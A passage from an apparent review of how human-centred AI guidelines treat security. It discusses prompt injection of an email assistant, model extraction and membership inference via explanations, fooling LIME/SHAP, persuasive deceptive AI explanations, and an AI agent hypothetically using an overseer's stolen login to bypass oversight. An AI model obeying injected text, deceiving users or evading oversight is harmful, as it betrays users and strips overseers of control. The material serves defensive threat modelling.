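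The guideline on global controls comes closest to preventing the attack. It recommends letting users decide what the system monitors and how it behaves. The team merged two earlier candidate guidelines into it, on changing privacy permissions and on a private mode. With a suitable setting, the user could have kept the assistant away from password-reset messages. Products in the study violated this guideline more often than they followed it. One participant found an email filter that could only be turned on or off for all messages.

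The designer therefore has to ask further questions at each stage of use. At the start, users need to know what a stranger could make the assistant do, as well as what they can do with it themselves. During use, the system needs to track who wrote each piece of text. The designer also needs to know which actions nobody can undo when something goes wrong, and who can alter the assistant's memory over time. Some of the 18 guidelines, such as learning from user behaviour, can also make an attack easier.

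Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk areas such as semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems may need specialised guidelines. The email feature in their study only sorted messages by importance. An assistant that can pay bills is more like a financial system, so a designer who relies only on the 18 guidelines is applying them beyond the range in which Amershi and colleagues were confident. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a website for practitioners, provides examples for each guideline and a workbook for deciding which ones to prioritise. A team that plans an agent with the workbook should add its security requirements to the same list, so that it can weigh them against the other demands on its time.

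### Security as a part of safety

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, has a wider audience in mind: researchers and practitioners across the whole field of human-AI interaction. The chapter opens a book whose authors come from more than ten disciplines. Xu's framework rests on eight principles:

1. transparency and explainability
2. human control and empowerment
3. alignment with human values and ethics
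4. user experience
5. human augmentation and human-led collaboration
6. safety and robustness
7. accountability and responsibility
8. sustainability

Xu's sixth principle covers attacks. He writes that safety-critical systems should keep working "during disruptions or adversarial conditions", and recommends real-time anomaly detection, user alerts, emergency shutdowns and a recovery process that people can follow. He also includes logs and audit trails under his principle of accountability, and the power to override the system under his principle of human control.

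All of this would help the email assistant. But Xu treats attacks and malfunctions together, which is a weakness because they behave differently. Unlike a worn-out sensor, an attacker can study the alarm meant to detect the problem and stay below its threshold. An anomaly detector might have missed the attack on the reset links, which used only the assistant's everyday actions. A designer who adopts Xu's sixth principle still has to work out who the attacker is, what they can reach, and how to stop an attack that looks like normal work.

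The two fields also use some of the same words differently. In his 2026 handbook chapter, Xu lists "vulnerability" among the limitations of AI, by which he means that a system may perform poorly in situations unlike its training data. To a security engineer, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A designer and a security engineer could sit in the same meeting, agree that the team has dealt with the system's vulnerabilities, and mean quite different things. (The chapter does count security risks among the harms of badly designed or misused AI.)

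The framework may be most useful for deciding when to do the security work. Xu extends the International Organization for Standardization's human-centred design process across the life of an AI system, from defining the problem to monitoring after release. A team can draw up its threat model when it gathers requirements, attack its prototypes when it tests them with users, and look for intrusions when it monitors the finished product.

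*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) offers some evidence on whether Xu's treatment of security is typical. The preprint appeared in July 2026, but it is a version of an earlier conference paper, and its literature search covers 2014 to 2024, so it includes little or nothing written with today's agents in mind. Herrmann found 795 papers, narrowed them to 13 and added five more from their reference lists. From these 18 he extracted 44 aspects of human-centred AI and sorted them into eight groups: transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance (offering the user several different outputs), benefits and well-being, and safety.

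Security is neither one of Herrmann's groups nor an aspect within one. The closest entries are "technical robustness and safety" and "data quality, integrity and access", both under safety, and "awareness of misuse", under transparency. Yet his background section quotes a list of common principles that includes privacy, security and accountability. Two other principles from that list, inclusiveness and reliability, appear in his groups with the same source cited, but security does not.

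The review suggests that a designer could read widely in the human-centred literature without finding a security requirement. This evidence is limited because only one author did the sorting. Every search term also contained the phrase "human-centered artificial intelligence", so the search would have missed most security guidance, where the phrase seldom appears.

### Guidelines that name security

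Herrmann's comparison was with socio-technical design, an older tradition that treats people, their organisation and their technology as a single system. He and his colleagues had already written eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, for evaluating such systems. They derived the heuristics from 173 items in 17 papers and checked them against 306 problems from 13 cases. The cases came from settings such as health care and manufacturing, and only one involved AI.

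Two of these eight heuristics mention security. The heuristic on information exchange recommends technical support for the quality, security and accountability of information. The heuristic on supportive technology lists security alongside usability, accessibility and avoiding the consequences of misuse, and Herrmann adds that the whole system should be able to return quickly to an error-free state. These brief mentions give designers little to work from. Even so, it is a little odd that heuristics for conventional office technology include security while the guidelines for AI, which gives attackers more ways in, mostly leave it out.

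Herrmann argues that, under the socio-technical approach, organisations can also arrange their work to compensate for the shortcomings of AI, and that writers on human-centred AI neglect this. To guard against a false invoice like the one from the plumber, a company can require its accounts department to telephone a supplier before changing any bank details. That rule works however badly the model reads the invoice. A private user of the email assistant has no accounts department, so the designer has to build an equivalent check into the product. Herrmann also recommends that people be able to trace the information behind an AI system's output. A user who could see that a request to forward messages came from a stranger's email would have a good reason to refuse it.

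*Assessing Usability and Cybersecurity of AI Systems through the Human-Centered Design*, a paper by Barletta, Calvano and colleagues for a June 2025 symposium, proposes an approach to evaluating AI systems that gives cybersecurity equal standing with human-computer interaction and with ethics and law. The evaluators study the users and their surroundings, use what they learn to set security requirements, and rank the features by user feedback and threat analysis. They then test the design with users and provide training and support. The cybersecurity component starts from confidentiality, integrity and availability and adds six more items, including authorisation, resilience, and monitoring and logging.

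Barletta and colleagues describe the approach as theoretical and have not yet tried it on a real system. They explain what a designer should assess but leave the practical criteria for judging it to later work. They also call humans the weakest link in security and rely partly on training to compensate. Whitten and Tygar's experiment suggests some caution about training, since participants had instructions to encrypt but still struggled because the program was hard to understand.

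| Guideline set | Written for | Treatment of security | What a designer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman: 15 recommendations | Teams, managers, overseers | Part of a general aim | Tests by attackers; logs the system cannot alter |
| Amershi and colleagues: 18 guidelines | Interface designers | Absent | Limits on access; a way to tell strangers' text from the user's |
| Xu: eight principles | Researchers and practitioners | Part of safety | Named adversaries; defences against attacks that look normal |
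| Herrmann: eight groups of AI guidelines | Researchers | No entry; partly covered by safety | An explicit security requirement |
| Herrmann: eight socio-technical heuristics | Evaluators of work systems | Named in two of the eight | Specific threats and controls |
| Barletta and colleagues: three components | Evaluators of AI systems | A stated requirement | Measurable criteria; evidence from real use |

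### What security agencies expect of providers and users

Security guidelines risk the opposite weakness of neglecting the user. The best-known international set is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, published in 2023 with partners from 16 other countries. It covers design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies call cybersecurity a necessary precondition for safety, privacy, fairness and reliability, whereas the human-centred guidelines tend to treat security as part of safety.

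In their guidelines, NCSC and CISA argue mainly that the provider of an AI system, meaning the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name, should take responsibility for its users' security. Their reason is that an AI product often combines models, data and services from several companies, and its users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and advise them how to use the product securely.

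Several recommendations follow from this. Ideally, the most secure setting should be the only one; otherwise, it should be the default. Providers should explain riskier capabilities and make users opt in to them. They should also state plainly which parts of security users are responsible for, and supply good audit logs at no extra charge. For the email assistant, this would mean keeping payments off until the user has read what could go wrong and turned them on. In the Instagram case, Meta said intruders could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication. By the agencies' reasoning, a company that leaves such a protection off by default shares responsibility for the consequences.

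NCSC and CISA also cover topics missing from the 18 interface guidelines. They mention prompt injection by name, and they recommend restricting the actions of AI components that can change files or send output to other systems. They advise providers to give users helpful output without revealing details that an attacker could use.

But the agencies do not explain how a provider would find out whether users have understood any of this. A provider could follow the advice to explain riskier capabilities by displaying a page of text that nobody reads. The methods of Amershi and colleagues would help here, because a team could give the explanation to a few dozen people and check what they take it to mean. The agencies also describe the user simply as the one who provides inputs and receives outputs, while noting that supply chains have become more complicated. This description fits agents poorly.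 Strangers provide much of the email assistant's input, and its output may go to a third person while the user is doing something else.

### Human oversight and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

The guidelines described so far are all voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both human oversight and cybersecurity in the AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two main ways. It can have a use that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. It can also be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

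Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

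Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, output or performance. The article lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase about inputs probably covers prompt injection, which the article doesn't name. Because the article groups cybersecurity with accuracy and robustness, Barletta and colleagues conclude that it is not a standalone requirement. They add that providers must assess cybersecurity risks before putting a high-risk system on the EU market and, under Article 9, manage risks continuously over its life.

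The two articles apply to the same system, so a designer has to satisfy both. If the networked pain pump counts as high-risk, hospital staff must be able to stop it under Article 14, while Article 15 requires that outsiders cannot. The alarms that staff depend on need protection too, because an attacker who suppresses them can prevent oversight without tampering with the pump itself. The Act leaves the details of how to do this to providers and to the technical standards written to support it.

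Many automated AI systems fall outside these duties. A private person's email assistant is probably not high-risk, though a similar agent that sorts job applications for an employer would be. Driverless cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle rules, and Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly. Designers of systems that are not high-risk can still use the two articles as a checklist, which covers oversight and security together, unlike most academic sets of guidelines.

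The date from which the two articles bind providers has been in dispute. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Because the 2024 dates may no longer apply, anyone who has to comply should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

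## Where security and human-centred goals help or hinder each other

Human-centred design calls for AI systems that are transparent, personalised, easy to use and open to human control. Each of these goals can help to stop an attack but can also give an attacker something to exploit. Designers can avoid much more of this conflict for some goals than for others.

### What explanations give away

Transparency helps defenders because people who know what a system normally does are more likely to notice when it does something else. Ditz and colleagues add that information about a system's components, training data and dependencies makes attacks easier to detect, although they do not measure the effect. An explanation of a single action can also help, for instance by tracing a request to a stranger's email.

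An attacker can read the same explanations. One common kind reports a gradient, showing how sensitive the output is to each input. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues point out what this means for a linear model like the simplified stop-sign detector, where $w$ is the list of weights:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_x f(x) = w$$

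The gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model. That includes the sign of every weight, which is what an attacker needs to design an adversarial input.

Copying a neural network takes more queries, but explanations still greatly reduce the number an attacker needs. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that a copy of a handwritten-digit network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only a label. For two larger image networks, explanations cut the number of queries roughly tenfold. A designer can give ranked reasons instead of exact numbers and limit how many explanations each account can request. However, an attacker with many accounts can still collect explanations slowly, and honest users can no longer check the exact figures.

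Explanations can also expose the people whose records are in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already holds a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive, since being in the data of a diabetes study implies having diabetes.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested several kinds of explanation. The kind that leaked the most about the training data shows users the training records that most influenced a decision. The researchers trained simple models on 2,000 records of diabetic patients from US hospitals, then requested an explanation of each patient's prediction, which returned five training records. In 63% of cases the patient's own record was among the five, so an attacker who saw it could be certain that the patient was in the training data. For children under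 ten the figure was 100%, though each training set included only about four of them.

Shokri and colleagues also tried to rebuild training data without having any records at the start. Their first method searches for inputs on which the records already found have no influence. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 records from a set of dog and fish pictures, but only about 4% of the hospital records and 5% of a set of census records. The hospital data had 127 features per record and the pictures had 2,048, so the search had much less room in the hospital data.

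Gradient explanations leak information about the training data less directly. Training tends to make a model confident about its training records, so small changes to those records barely affect its output, which means their gradients are small. An attacker can guess that a record with small gradients was in the training data. This attack worked on two datasets with hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no features, but did no better than guessing on the hospital and census records. It also failed against two explanation methods that query the model on many altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that such methods are not vulnerable.

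Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, have since cast doubt on that conjecture with a stronger attack. They allowed the attacker to misclassify only one non-member in 1,000, a test in which pure guessing finds 0.1% of the members. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, the attacks found these shares of the members:

| Explanation method | How it works | 2019 attack | 2026 attack | 2026 attack after hardening |
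|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one | 0.1% | 43.5% | 15.9% |
| SHAP | Removes parts of the image in many combinations and shares out the credit | 0.2% | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to the answers on altered copies | 0.2% | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran the attack 20 times and kept the best run, and their attacker already had some of the training pictures. In a test on everyday pictures, removing the attacker's training pictures reduced the share found through LIME from 10.3% to 4.6%, but the share found through SHAP stayed at about 5%.

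To harden these four methods, they searched for settings that leak less. For methods without settings, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added noise. They report little loss of usefulness, but they measure usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every input would get a perfect score. They also did not ask users whether the hardened explanations still made sense. The hardening has no formal guarantee. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, does have one, but it reduced the models' performance by 2.5 to 10%.

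A designer should probably start by reducing overfitting, in which a model memorises its training records instead of learning general patterns. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies overfitting as a main cause of membership leakage, and reducing it usually makes a model better on new cases as well. It does not protect patients when an explanation displays their real records. The designer can show invented cases instead, which protects the patients, but the explanation then no longer shows the evidence the model learned from.

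### Explanations that mislead

The company that built a system can also make its explanations false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to get a racist model past a regulator. Using data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that labelled defendants high-risk if and only if they were African American.

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by querying the model with altered copies of the case, many of which look unlike any real defendant. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to spot these copies, then built a model that used race when a case looked real and an irrelevant, made-up feature when it looked artificial. LIME named the irrelevant feature as the top reason in 100% of the test cases, although the model still judged every real defendant by race. SHAP was harder to fool. The trick removed race from first place in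 84% of cases, or 67% when the model used two made-up features, and the disguised model matched the undisguised racist model on only 91% of real defendants.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and tried to remedy it by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination withstood more accurate detectors than SHAP alone did, and it failed more gradually than LIME. However, they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and a company that knew about the remedy would build a new detector.

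The regulator can defend against this better by examining decisions on real cases as well as explanations. Counting high-risk labels by race would have exposed this model immediately. A model that discriminates more subtly could still pass, particularly if the company chooses which cases the regulator sees.

The fluent explanations that language models give can mislead people. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged trivia items or news headlines with an AI system's help. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than both deceptive verdicts without an explanation and honest explanations.

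In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation, and their average trust was then 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The wrong answers they trusted most came with citations or proofs in a neutral tone, much as an expert would write. Participants only rated their trust and risked nothing by it, so the study does not show how many would have acted on a wrong answer, for example by sending money.

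For the email assistant, this suggests showing evidence the user can check. Suppose it proposes to pay the plumber's false invoice. A paragraph on why the invoice looks genuine could make matters worse. Displaying the new account number beside the one the user paid last time would be more useful. Ordinary software would fetch both numbers so the model cannot change them. This doesn't help with a first payment, when there is no earlier number to compare.

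### Memory that an attacker can corrupt or steal

Personalisation can improve security because a system that stores a user's habits can detect departures from them. An assistant with a record of the rent being the same amount on the same day each time could question a request for twice as much. But an attacker can also corrupt the stored information with lasting effect, as with the false note about the landlord's bank account.

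An assistant's notes about its user are also worth stealing, because they leave out the clutter of a mailbox and keep what matters: who the user's doctor is, when the house is empty, which bills are late. Xu expects AI systems to go further and use sensors to recognise users' physiological, cognitive and emotional states. A thief who took such records would learn things that the user had never written down, and unlike a stolen password, that information could not be changed afterwards.

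The designer can store preferences separately from facts that control an action. The assistant might write its own note that the user dislikes early meetings, but keep bank details in a list that only the user can edit. Each note should record its source and date, so that a user who discovers a malicious email can delete everything the assistant learned from it. Notes unused for some months can expire.

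Some of the conflict remains. Expiry dates delete notes the user wanted the assistant to keep, and few people will check a list of notes for false ones. The assistant must be able to read true notes to use them, so an attacker who controls the assistant can read them too.

### Override in the wrong hands

Human override limits harm by letting a person stop or correct a system that has gone wrong. It works only if the person's commands take priority over the system's decisions. An attacker who obtains an overseer's login therefore gains more power than one who misleads the system. Ditz and colleagues note that the attacker's commands will look like the overseer's. They also consider an AI agent that finds the overseer's login through badly secured tools and uses it to bypass oversight.

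*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity* (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes an imbalance between people who can provide or withdraw a service and people who depend on it. A patient on a networked pain pump depends on whoever can switch it off. If one control-centre login can both pause a pump and raise its dose, anyone who steals that login can overdose any patient on the network.

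Least privilege suggests dividing those powers. A single member of staff could pause a pump remotely, while raising a dose would require someone at the bedside. The pump could also enforce a maximum dose that no remote command can exceed. An attacker could still pause hundreds of pumps at once and leave the patients in pain. The designer could limit how many pumps one login can pause in an hour, but the limit would also delay staff trying to stop the pumps if a faulty update made them all dangerous. Protecting the overseers makes a stolen login less likely, but the designer still has to weigh these two risks.

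The best fallback also depends on the system. Stopping the email assistant is nearly always safe, but a driverless car that stops abruptly on a motorway is a hazard. The car's override should instead bring it to a safe place, which takes longer and needs more of its software to be working.

### Monitoring the people a system serves

Monitoring catches misuse that no one noticed at the time. Meta could have discovered the abuse of its support assistant much sooner by checking for reset links sent to addresses that did not match the accounts. But useful monitoring often records the users as well as the system. Ditz and colleagues give the example of an AI system that advises doctors. Its overseers need detailed information about the patient to judge its advice, so the monitoring system holds a second copy of the medical records, which an attacker can steal.

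With the email assistant, the problem also affects outsiders. A log of everything it reads would include emails from friends who never agreed to monitoring and may not know the assistant exists.

A log can serve much of its purpose without storing the full text of messages. It can record each action, when it happened, and which message led to it, while the message stays in the mailbox. It can also store a fingerprint of the message, a short code computed from the text, so an investigator can later check whether a recovered copy is genuine. The system should record any access to the log and delete old entries.

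However, the short record can miss attacks that are visible only in the text. If the attacker makes the assistant delete the malicious email, no one can recover its text from the fingerprint. One compromise is to keep full copies for a few days and only the short record after that, but a few days may be too short, since Meta took weeks to notice the abuse of its support assistant.

Deleting the original data may also protect people less than it seems to. The review *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023) describes attacks that use a model's prediction and its explanation to reconstruct the picture a user submitted. A company that deletes its users' pictures but keeps the explanations in a log may therefore still hold much of the information in those pictures.

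### Ease of use and the missing pause

Ease of use improves security when it prevents errors, such as PGP users encrypting messages with the wrong key. It can harm security when it removes a chance to notice a problem. Typing in an account number to pay a bill is tedious, but it makes the payer look at the number. An assistant that pays on a one-word command removes both the typing and the need to look at the number.

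The pain pump's lock between doses is a deliberate pause. It causes the patient little inconvenience because it interrupts only the one action that could kill. The email assistant could likewise pay a familiar bill at once but hold the first payment to any new account until the next day, with a notice that lets the user cancel.

Pausing too often for approval causes approval fatigue, so the designer has to choose which actions require a pause. Attackers can then target the actions that don't. If the assistant delays only payments to new accounts, a thief who has an account with the same energy company as the user could ask it to pay the thief's bill. The delay will also hold up some users who have an honest reason to pay a new account that day.

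### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

One view holds that security and usability inherently conflict. Security restricts what people can do, and a system cannot always distinguish an honest user from an attacker impersonating them, so anything that is easy for the user is also easy for the attacker. The clearest example is a linear model. Its exact gradient is its list of weights, so a designer cannot publish the gradient and keep the weights secret, whatever the interface.

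The opposing view is that poor design creates most of the conflict. Whitten and Tygar's experiment supports this view, since PGP failed to keep messages secret because it was hard to use. Meta's recovery tool also supports it, because the missing check would not have inconvenienced honest users, who ask for the link at the address already on the account. Abbas and colleagues argue that people tend to frame cybersecurity in technical terms and pay too little attention to human factors. Their evidence comes from workshops and a literature review, so it suggests why designs might be poor but not how much better they could be.

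Both views can be true of different products. Some designs are less secure and harder to use than another design for the same task, so switching to the better one improves both. Other designs are already so good that improving either security or usability worsens the other. The disagreement is largely about how many real products are in the second group.

*DeepLeak* comes close to drawing this plot for explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings and random seeds for each method and compared leakage with stability. For SHAP and LIME, some settings cut leakage sharply with hardly any loss of stability, so the default settings leaked more than necessary. But for ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples, less leakage meant less stable explanations in the tests on everyday pictures. The study also weakens an earlier argument for the trade-off.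 *SoK: Taming the Triangle* repeats the conclusion that "privacy comes at the cost of explanation quality", which came from Shokri and colleagues' finding that LIME and SmoothGrad resisted their attack. Those methods turned out to leak under a better attack, so their lower quality gave less privacy than it had seemed to.

To settle the question for a product such as the email assistant, researchers would need to give several teams the same task, then measure how often determined attackers succeed against each design and how quickly and accurately ordinary people get their work done with it. All the designs would have to offer the same functions, because a team could otherwise improve security by leaving out payments. If redesigns kept improving both measures, poor design would be the better explanation. If the best designs from independent teams all gave up one for the other, the trade-off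 view would gain support, although only a proof, like the one for the linear model, could rule out a better design.

Until such studies exist, a designer does best to start with changes that take nothing away from users, such as adding a missing check or fixing a default setting that leaks information.

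## Drawing up a threat model that includes people

Threat modelling is the usual way to look for missing checks before an attacker finds them. A threat model is a structured account of what a designer must protect, from whom, and how it could be harmed.

### From diagram to gap check

Published versions of the procedure divide it up differently but follow much the same order. Ditz and colleagues use four steps, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has five. Applied to the email assistant, the work goes like this:

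1. Draw the data flows: where data comes from, which parts of the system handle it, and where it goes. *ATAG* (2025), a method for mapping attacks on AI agents, models an automatic email responder as a fetcher, a categoriser, a prioritiser and a drafter, with an orchestrator directing them. Only the fetcher and the drafter connect to the outside mail server. But the diagram shows data flowing from the fetcher through the categoriser to the drafter, so a stranger's words can influence the replies.
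2. Mark the entry points, the exit points and the changes of privilege. Strangers can get text in through emails, invitations and tool descriptions. Data can get out through sent messages, payment references and any web address that the software fetches automatically. A privilege boundary is a line between parts of the system with different rights, such as the one between the assistant and the bank.
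3. List the assets. The money, the messages and the stored credentials are obvious, but the user's trust in the assistant is an asset too.
4. Identify threats by going through the diagram and asking what could go wrong at each point. Microsoft recommends recording who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they do and what happens as a result.
5. Choose countermeasures, and make each one a task that somebody has to finish and test.
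6. Check for gaps. The team questions its assumptions, for example that everyone who logs in means well, and considers what would happen if each defence failed.

In ordinary software, trust boundaries run between programs or computers. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds one at the process that assembles the model's input, because the user's request and a stranger's email are combined there into one text. It also advises teams to find out where the system requires human approval and what enforces it. If only a sentence in the assistant's instructions stops it from making a payment without approval, the diagram should not show a boundary there.

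The last two steps matter because a team can identify a threat and still fail to stop it. Anyone modelling threats to Meta's support assistant would probably have thought of a stranger asking for somebody else's reset link, but writing that down would not have added the missing check.

Microsoft suggests a meeting of at least two hours, with the first hour spent agreeing on how the system works. It recommends inviting engineers, product owners, security analysts and testers, but does not mention users. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to people rather than to systems, and who treat those people as the experts on their own risks. Someone who has left a controlling partner might point out that the partner can still edit a shared calendar. An engineer could easily miss this, since the partner's access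 is legitimate. Usman and colleagues found no fixed procedure that a product team could copy, but a team can at least interview a few likely users before the meeting.

### The six STRIDE categories

For step 4, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote it for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. They define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on a system, so overreach by the assistant counts as a threat even when nobody is attacking. A vulnerability is a characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is an action that exploits it.

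Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams with threat modelling, paired each category with the property it violates:

| Category | Property violated | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger sends an invoice in the plumber's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the landlord's stored bank details |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can establish who ordered a payment |
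| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Private messages reach an outsider |
| Denial of service | Availability | The assistant gets stuck in a loop and stops answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A parcel tracker gains use of the bank account |

The team considers all six categories for each element of the diagram, so it has 60 questions to answer for a diagram with ten elements. According to Shostack, Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

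Repudiation is the category that changes most when the system is an AI agent. Shostack's examples are people who deny sending an email or modifying a file. The assistant's user may honestly deny making a payment that the assistant made. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), an adaptation for generative AI, replaces the category with "provenance loss", meaning that nobody can trace an output to its source.

Some attacks fit several categories. Ditz and colleagues discuss prompt injection under both tampering and repudiation, and it may also result in information disclosure. The overlap does little harm if the team uses the categories as reminders and doesn't argue about where each threat belongs. More seriously, a team can answer all 60 questions and still miss a flaw in the overall design. Microsoft warns that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

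Kohnfelder and Garg also listed threats that software cannot fully address, including an administrator who turns against the organisation, and recommended policies and procedures to deal with them. An AI system that depends on human oversight has more people in such positions, and an attacker may have reason to target them.

### Human oversight as something to protect

Most research on human oversight investigates whether people can do it well, but Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, investigate how to keep it secure. They model oversight as if it were a computer application and apply the procedure above to it.

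Ditz and colleagues' diagram has six parts: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software that supports them, their superiors, and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. Five privilege boundaries separate these parts, and "privilege" here includes the right to intervene. The entry points are the users' login, the overseers' login and the superiors' access. The exit points are the AI's output, the response to an overseer's login, and the reports to superiors.

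The list of assets is the most original part. It includes the overseers' credentials, any user data that the oversight system stores, and the familiar trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ditz and colleagues add four conditions from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four hold:

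- Knowledge of the system, which they call epistemic access. The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Power to intervene, or causal power. The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not allow.
- Self-control. The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
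- Fitting intentions. The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs this.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An overseer without the power to intervene is therefore not to blame for failing to prevent harm, even if preventing it is part of their job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

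Sterz and colleagues deliberately left words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in their definitions, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. As a result, a designer cannot tell from the definitions how much knowledge or power is enough. The four conditions also rest on an argument about what effectiveness means rather than on observations of overseers at work. Two years later, Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, wrote that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". A designer can still use the four as a checklist, since it is hard to imagine good oversight by someone who lacks any of them.

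Once the conditions are on the list of assets, STRIDE applies to them as it does to data. In the analysis by Ditz and colleagues, tampering threatens the overseers' knowledge of the system, elevation of privilege threatens their power to intervene, and denial of service threatens both. Repudiation can affect all four conditions. Information disclosure mainly threatens the credentials and user data.

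STRIDE was designed for software, and its categories do not always fit human oversight well. Ditz and colleagues classify spoofing as a threat to self-control because the system attributes an impostor's actions to the real overseer. But under Sterz and colleagues' definition of self-control, the real overseer may still be in full control of their own actions. Ditz and colleagues also put bribery and coercion under repudiation, where a team might not think to look for them. A team would do better to give pressure on staff its own heading.

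They recommend six groups of countermeasures, which they call a minimal set:

- Intrusion detection: sensors watch the computers and network around the oversight system, and software analyses what they record.
- Encryption: this protects data in transit and in storage, including credentials.
- Network management: monitoring and filtering keep a flood of traffic from cutting overseers off.
- Transparency: besides making attacks easier to detect, a record of the system's components supports audits.
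- Training: staff practise recognising manipulation and learn how to report threats, bribes and conflicts of interest.
- Red teaming: an independent group simulates attackers to find weaknesses, and repeats the exercise as the system changes.

Four of the six measures would appear in almost any plan for securing a computer network. Training is the main measure aimed at the overseers themselves, and it would not help someone who is too tired or hurried to use it. Sterz and colleagues are more useful here because they list job design, time pressure and exhaustion among the factors that help or hinder oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) goes further, suggesting that a motivating, satisfying job may make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions.

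Nobody has tested the six groups as protection for a working oversight system. Ditz and colleagues modelled an abstract system with no particular hardware or software, and they leave it to future research to evaluate how well common measures work for oversight. Their worked example, an AI system that helps doctors interpret eye scans, covers only one threat per category, and they say a full analysis could run to hundreds of pages. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that designers should evaluate human involvement as a security control rather than assume it is sufficient. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, likewise lists human supervisors' comprehension as one of four kinds of target in agent systems.

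The doctors in the eye-scan example also have two roles. They use the AI system's suggestions and oversee the system, so a doctor who reports its mistake may have to admit to having acted on it. Ditz and colleagues recommend spreading oversight among several parties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that consumer agents also blur the line between user and overseer when they ask their users for approval. The email assistant's user wants the bill paid but is also supposed to be suspicious of it. The developer can add a second overseer by having staff look for patterns across many accounts, such as a sudden run of payments to one new recipient. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. This oversight requires access to data about users, so it belongs on the diagram as well.

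### Why a well-meaning person might fail

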